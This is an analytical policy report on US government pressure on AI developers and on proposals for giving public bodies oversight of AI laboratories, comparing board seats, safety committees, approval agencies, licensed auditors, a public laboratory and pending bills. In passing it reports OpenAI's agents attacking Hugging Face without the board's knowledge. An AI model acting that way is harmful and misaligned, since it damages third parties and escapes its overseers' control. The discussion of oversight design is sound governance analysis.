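Anthropic and OpenAI replied on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They did not announce a pause. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

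The NSA may have had an excellent reason to ask. Encryption protects bank transfers and medical records, and replacing a broken system takes years, so publishing an attack too early could do enormous damage. But the agency also breaks codes, so it benefits from knowing about a weakness that foreign governments have not found, and it might prefer that nobody fix it quickly. Without published reasons, outsiders cannot tell which concern mattered more.

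The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues nobody can assume such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, a pause by two American companies would mainly delay the people trying to repair the systems.

### Which powers had law behind them

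The government used several different powers in these episodes, and they had very different legal foundations:

| Power | Statute | Published reasons | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing another supplier | Ordinary purchasing law | A January 2026 policy on AI contracts | Neither court objected |
| Excluding Anthropic from Pentagon systems | Two statutes | A four-page memo, disclosed after Anthropic sued | One ruling for each side |
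| Banning contractors from all business with Anthropic | None that allowed it | A social media post | Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Testing by CAISI | None that makes developers take part | The agreements and the June order | Little to challenge if refusal is free |
| Holding up models in summer 2026 | Export control law for Anthropic's; none clearly set out for GPT-5.6 | Very few | No known case |
| Asking for a pause in cryptography research | None cited | None | No known case |

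The table omits the Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act because Hegseth never carried it out. The threat was based on a statute, but a company can give in to such a threat without a judge ever deciding whether the statute permits what was threatened.

Anthropic could challenge the blacklist in court because the government had signed a document and named a law. Informal pressure, such as a phone call, is much harder to challenge. The Supreme Court offered some protection in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), a case about a New York regulator accused of pressing insurers to drop the gun-rights group. It held that officials may not coerce private companies to punish someone else's speech. But a polite request is lawful, and a company that needs the government's goodwill will rarely go to court to prove that a request was a threat.

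### Would clearer law restrain the state?

Supporters of legal backing for AI safety can reasonably reply that governments will pressure powerful AI companies whether or not Congress passes a safety law. Without one, officials improvise, as they did with GPT-5.6 and apparently with the cryptography request. A statute would limit officials as well as developers if it specified which dangers justify holding back a model, who decides, and how to appeal.

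The blacklisting shows why this reply is only partly right. Congress had written rules for it. Before using section 3252, the defense secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify congressional committees. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by its intelligence chief. Hegseth announced his decision on social media before going through the formal process, and Lin found nothing in the files to show which less intrusive measures he had considered. The Pentagon admitted to her court that it had made procedural errors.

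The safeguards worked in California because a judge enforced them quickly, but they did much less in Washington. The D.C. Circuit treated any failure to give advance notice as harmless because Anthropic had been able to object afterwards. It ruled 200 days after Anthropic sued, when the Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Claude had already passed. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* argues that courts should defer on national security only where officials have used their expertise. That rule would be sensible here, given how thin the Pentagon's memo was.

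A badly written safety law could give the government more power to coerce AI developers. Suppose that in February 2026 developers had needed a federal licence to release a new model, and that the agency could refuse one for any "risk to national security". Hegseth would not have needed a supply-chain statute, because someone could have quietly told Anthropic that its next licence looked doubtful. The company would then have risked losing all its customers, not just the Pentagon and its contractors. If the law instead allowed refusal only when a model failed a published test, such as a test of whether it helps users make biological weapons, the same threat would be much harder to make and easier to challenge.

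The wording of a statute's definition therefore matters at least as much as the statute's existence, since the term "adversary" protected Anthropic and "any person" did not. It would also help if agencies had to give written reasons before a decision takes effect, if a court could rule within weeks, and if an agency that wants to use a model could not be the one that judges its safety. Informal requests are harder to control, but Congress could require agencies to record them and report them to a committee, in secret if necessary. This would do little harm to an agency with a good reason to ask for a pause.

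None of these safeguards would be reliable if the same people controlled the executive, the legislature and the courts. Bengio proposes sharing control among several governments. California and the European Union already provide a weaker version of this through their own AI laws, which the Pentagon cannot waive in a contract dispute. An organisation's sources of money also affect how easily it can refuse a government. Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon because it had many other customers. LawZero gets most of its money from two governments, so refusing a similar demand from either would be much harder.

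## Proposals for giving public bodies a role in AI laboratories

The Pentagon could punish Anthropic but had no say in how the company was run. Several proposals aim to make AI safer by giving public bodies such a say. They range from a single board seat to a laboratory that governments own.

### A public seat on the board

In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) suggest that regulators could insist on appointing directors or observers at AI companies. They would limit this to "just one or a few seats", giving regulators information and some voice but not control. Unlike directors, observers cannot vote and can only listen and read board papers, as Microsoft could at OpenAI for a while after Sam Altman's return in 2023.

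They compare this to a proposal for regulators to hold a golden share in the largest banks. A golden share lets its owner veto certain decisions, however little of the company it owns. The US government took one in U.S. Steel in 2025 as a condition of letting a Japanese company buy the steelmaker. The vetoes it gained mainly protect American plants and jobs. A golden share in an AI developer could let the government veto the release of a model. But the government could demand the U.S. Steel share because the buyer needed its consent, much as OpenAI needed the consent of two states. It would need a new statute to get a seat or a golden share at every frontier developer.

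The statute would also have to specify what information a public director may share outside the company. Directors normally owe loyalty to the company and must keep its secrets, so a director who told a regulator about a worrying test result could breach these duties.

The main weakness of appointing public directors is that they would know only what reaches the board. As far as the public record shows, nobody told OpenAI's directors in early July 2026 what its agents were doing, and a public director would have been just as uninformed. Who appoints the director also matters. If the president had chosen one of Anthropic's directors, the Pentagon might have had an ally on the board while it was threatening the company. A fixed term and an appointing body outside the executive would reduce that risk.

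Newer proposals would instead place outsiders among the researchers. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, calls for a law requiring independent monitors inside AI companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a draft from three members of the House that would station government evaluators in the companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally. The Commerce Secretary could then block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

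An evaluator in OpenAI's offices would have been much more likely than a director to hear about the first alerts. But evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share the company's views, so the government would probably have to rotate them.

### A safety committee required by law

In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) propose that states amend their corporate law to require every AI start-up to have an AI Safety Committee on its board. The committee would have three members, all independent directors with expertise in AI safety. It would recommend compliance rules to the full board, require regular audits and create a structure for holding management to the rules. Fan and Nguyen model the committee on the audit committees of listed companies.

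Under this plan, the company would choose the committee's members, and no public body would appoint anyone or receive any information. The company might choose from a list of willing researchers on the National Venture Capital Association's website. That is an odd place for the list, since the association represents investors in the companies the committee is supposed to restrain.

The committee would also have no veto, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. It would be weaker than a real audit committee too, since federal law lets an audit committee hire and dismiss the outside auditor.

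A more basic problem is that Fan and Nguyen's committee would study AI's risks and benefits "to the corporation". In the two-developer example, a developer bore only $20 million of the $200 million in expected harm it caused. A committee could do its job perfectly and still approve a release that was terrible for everyone else. Legislators could fix this by requiring the committee to consider the public, as California did for OpenAI's directors on safety questions. It would be harder to stop a company from reincorporating in a state without the rule, and a law that covered only start-ups would miss Google and Meta.

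McDonnell and Rozenshtein would instead reward companies for putting a nonprofit in control. A regulator could inspect their safety tests less often, or the government could favor them when awarding contracts. In the most extreme version, only companies with an approved structure could develop AI. They would need a federal charter, which a regulator could revoke. This would give the state the kind of power over AI developers that Koonin said it has over banks.

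Some evidence supports nonprofit control. Foundations own many companies in Denmark, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein report that such companies usually do as well financially as ordinary ones, often with somewhat less risk. There is less evidence on their benefits to society, and most of these companies are not competing to raise more than $100 billion.

Another option is to let employees or AI safety organisations elect some directors. Relying on employees might be disappointing, since almost all of OpenAI's staff sided with Sam Altman against the board in 2023, and directors they had elected would probably not have been stricter with him.

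McDonnell and Rozenshtein worry most that an unusual corporate structure will reassure regulators and lead them to do less. That worry looks justified. OpenAI was controlled by a nonprofit and had a committee with power over releases when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so a regulator that had inspected it less often because of this structure would have made a mistake.

### Regulating the company or approving each model

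Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should apply to large AI developers as organisations rather than to individual models. Congress or a state would set a trigger, such as spending more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. They count five to ten American firms at the frontier.

The main argument for these proposals is that nobody has found a good way to define a dangerous model in advance. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding, yet it almost certainly used too little training compute to be covered by the California bill then under discussion. A trigger based on dangerous abilities would be worse, because developers could escape regulation by not looking for them. Some dangers, such as a saboteur on the staff or the theft of a powerful training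 method, do not come from a model's properties.

Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a developer might have to report regularly on any dangerous abilities it has found, and to report major decisions in between, whether it called the result a new model or an update. No official would join the board. They deliberately leave open how much power the regulator would have. It might only receive reports, or it might require the company to appoint a chief risk officer, or inspect continuously, as regulators do at nuclear plants. The regulator could therefore be given a veto, but the basic design does not include one.

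They contrast medicines with banking. A manufacturer can seldom make a pill more dangerous after it has left the factory, whereas a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. They think AI is more like banking. The Hugging Face attack supports this view, because an agency that only approved releases would have had no reason to look at OpenAI's unreleased prototype.

The main weakness of a $1 billion spending trigger is that dangerous AI may become cheap to build. The trigger would miss a $50 million project whose model could help people make biological weapons, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no good answer. They are less concerned about companies splitting up to avoid the rule, because the law already has ways to treat such companies as one. Three subsidiaries that each spent $400 million, for example, could be counted as a single company spending $1.2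 billion.

Schiff's MONITOR Act is closer to the way governments approve medicines, since a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A statute could improve the process if it gave companies written reasons and a right of appeal. But the agency would need narrow grounds for refusal and enough experts to judge a new model quickly.

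### Private overseers with a public licence

A government short of experts could license private organisations to check AI models. California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate these organisations. Developers could have volunteered to have their models certified, and the original version rewarded those who were certified with a defence in lawsuits over injuries. But overseers who compete for customers have a reason to be lenient, and a careless certificate might have made it harder for a victim to win compensation. The bill did not pass in 2025, and SB 53, which the legislature passed that year, contains no such scheme.

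Several federal proposals rely on licensed verifiers or auditors. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would license and oversee private verifiers, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). The official would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Under the draft Great American AI Act, licensed auditors would review whether a company follows its own safety framework and whether its safeguards are adequate, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

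An audit against a company's own framework is of little use if the framework is weak, and SB 53 has already given developers a reason to promise less. Campaign groups made a similar point in a September letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), in which they asked that the government, rather than AI companies, set binding standards and that audits be compulsory and independent. The SAFE AI Act would have the government set binding standards. FRONTIER contains no binding federal standards, according to Hashim and colleagues.

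Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises a draft bill that Anthropic has been circulating and that Politico obtained in October. Under the bill, developers could pay their evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

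Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that this could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The word "imminent" is a problem because tests of a new model seldom show that a disaster is about to happen. Still, a company that the government has just blacklisted has an honest reason, as well as a commercial one, to want narrow grounds for blocking a model. Removing "imminent" and keeping the list of dangers might satisfy both concerns.

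In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mark proposes copying financial regulation more closely. American brokers answer to FINRA, a private body that the federal securities regulator supervises. Each AI developer would have a seat on the equivalent AI body's board, and the supervising agency would have to approve the independent directors. Safety staff on loan from the developers would help write the audit rules, and industry money would pay for salaries that a government could not offer.

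This proposal would give legal force to an industry body like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The obvious weakness is capture, since the developers would help govern their own overseer. Mark replies that developers already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a formal process would at least be public. That is fair, but official status could also make weak rules look respectable, so the independent directors would need a majority.

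### A laboratory that governments own

Public ownership would remove private shareholders altogether. According to Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the US government will eventually have to bar private companies from working on the most transformative AI and run its own "AGI Manhattan Project". Others would prefer several countries to share a laboratory, as Bengio proposed in 2023. Supporters often call this a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory.

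CERN's member states control its strategy and money more than its daily research. Each state sends up to two delegates, typically an official and a scientist, to a council. Each state has one vote, although richer countries contribute more. The council sets the scientific programme, approves the budget and appoints the director-general, who runs the laboratory. CERN's founding convention rules out work for military purposes and requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available.

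Parts of CERN's model would suit AI badly. Publishing everything would be reckless if the results included a model that could help people make weapons, and Bengio's plan would have kept some work secret. CERN's council normally meets only a few times a year. It approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and the machine started up in 2008, with no company competing to build one first.

An AI laboratory modelled on CERN would need a treaty specifying who could stop an experiment between council meetings. The laboratory would also need far more money than CERN, whose budget is somewhat over a billion Swiss francs a year.

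The main weakness of a public laboratory is that it does nothing by itself to restrain private ones. Unless governments also limited what companies could build, it would be another competitor. If they did limit companies, as Aschenbrenner wants, whoever ran the public laboratory would have enormous power. Sharing that power among countries would help, for the reasons Bengio gives, though it would slow the work somewhat.

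Winter and Bullock argue for preparing to regulate before deciding on such drastic measures. Governments would build up testing staff, protect whistleblowers, require reports and write definitions that they can update quickly. This would cost taxpayers money but place little burden on companies. It seems worth doing whichever design a government chooses, because a public director, a licensing agency and a public laboratory would all need officials who understand the technology.

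### One worrying test

Suppose a laboratory plans to release a model on 1 April. On 1 March, one test suggests that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, while another finds no danger. A rival will release a similar model on 1 June. If the laboratory's two-month lead is worth $70 million, as in the earlier example, each day of delay costs it a little over $1 million. Its managers therefore have a financial reason to believe the test that found no danger.

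| Design | Who learns of the first test | Who decides, and how fast | If the laboratory disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public director | The director, if management tells the board | The board, within days | It outvotes the director, unless the government holds a veto |
| Safety committee | The committee, but no public body | The full board, within days | The board can reject the committee's advice |
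| Regulated company | The regulator, in a regular report or a notice before release | The company, on its own schedule, unless the law adds a veto | It releases the model if the law requires only disclosure |
| Approval agency | The agency, from the application | The agency, in weeks or months | It cannot release the model, but may appeal |
| Licensed overseer, under Anthropic's draft | The overseer, then the Commerce Department if the risk looks imminent | The government, after an assessment and up to 72 hours for the report | It can argue that the risk is not imminent |
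| Joint public laboratory | The director-general, then the member states | The director-general in days, or the council at its next meeting | The council can replace the director-general |

The presence of a rival makes a large difference because, with a public director or a safety committee at each company, the two boards still decide separately. If the laboratory waits until 1 June to run better tests, it loses its whole lead, and the rival's board may see the same evidence and release anyway.

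An approval agency can make both the laboratory and its rival wait. If each review takes ten weeks from the planned release date, the laboratory releases its model on 10 June and the rival on 10 August, so the laboratory keeps its two-month lead and has much less reason to hide the bad result. But this works only if the rival needs approval too. The US drug regulator aims to decide on an ordinary application in about ten months. If AI reviews took that long, a foreign rival outside the law would have the market to itself for eight months.

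A regulator that oversees both companies can also warn the rival to test for the same danger before June. No director or safety committee could easily do that, because the result is a trade secret. But the regulator must first learn of the result. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a critical safety incident covers loss of control and stolen models, among other things, but a dangerous ability found in a test would not count on its own. A separate House bill from June would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

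### Bills, bans and pauses

Congress has not passed any of these proposals. The main ones, as of early December 2026, are:

| Proposal | What public bodies could do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Test models inside companies, set standards, block models | Draft published on 2 December, with sponsors from both parties |
| MONITOR Act | Refuse approval for a release | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
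| FRONTIER Act | License private verifiers, block models | July bill, since revised without its Republican co-leader |
| Great American AI Act | License private auditors, override some state laws | Draft, not formally introduced |
| Senate negotiators' bill | Block unsafe models, override state laws | Draft reported in September |
| "Kill switch" bill | Order a shutdown in certain emergencies | Announced in the House in July, with support from both parties |
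| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI | Announced on 23 September |

Senate negotiators have a plan that would let the federal government block unsafe AI models and impose a duty of care on AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The Department of Homeland Security would have the power to shut models down, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). That power would be of little use against a model that people had already downloaded.

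The most far-reaching proposal is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. People who broke the ban could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty". Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

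The bill's definition of superintelligence also needs work. In Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it includes any system that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Today's best models arguably do that already. A court might have to decide whether a product that millions of people use is illegal, which is a poor way to settle the bill's most important question.

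Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI, the government's testing centre, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight. CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. These powers would address the racing that undermined the safety mandate in Gan's model. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, which would be relevant to an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

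Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, a long time in AI development, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

The sponsors say their bill would leave states free to go further. Representative Sara Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The Great American AI Act would instead override state and local laws on developing AI models for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

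On 7 December, California legislators introduced a package that includes emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Another bill would put independent safety auditors inside the leading AI companies (PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026)).

The federal bills will lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will then be in control, which should improve the chances of a hearing. But President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight and can veto whatever they pass.
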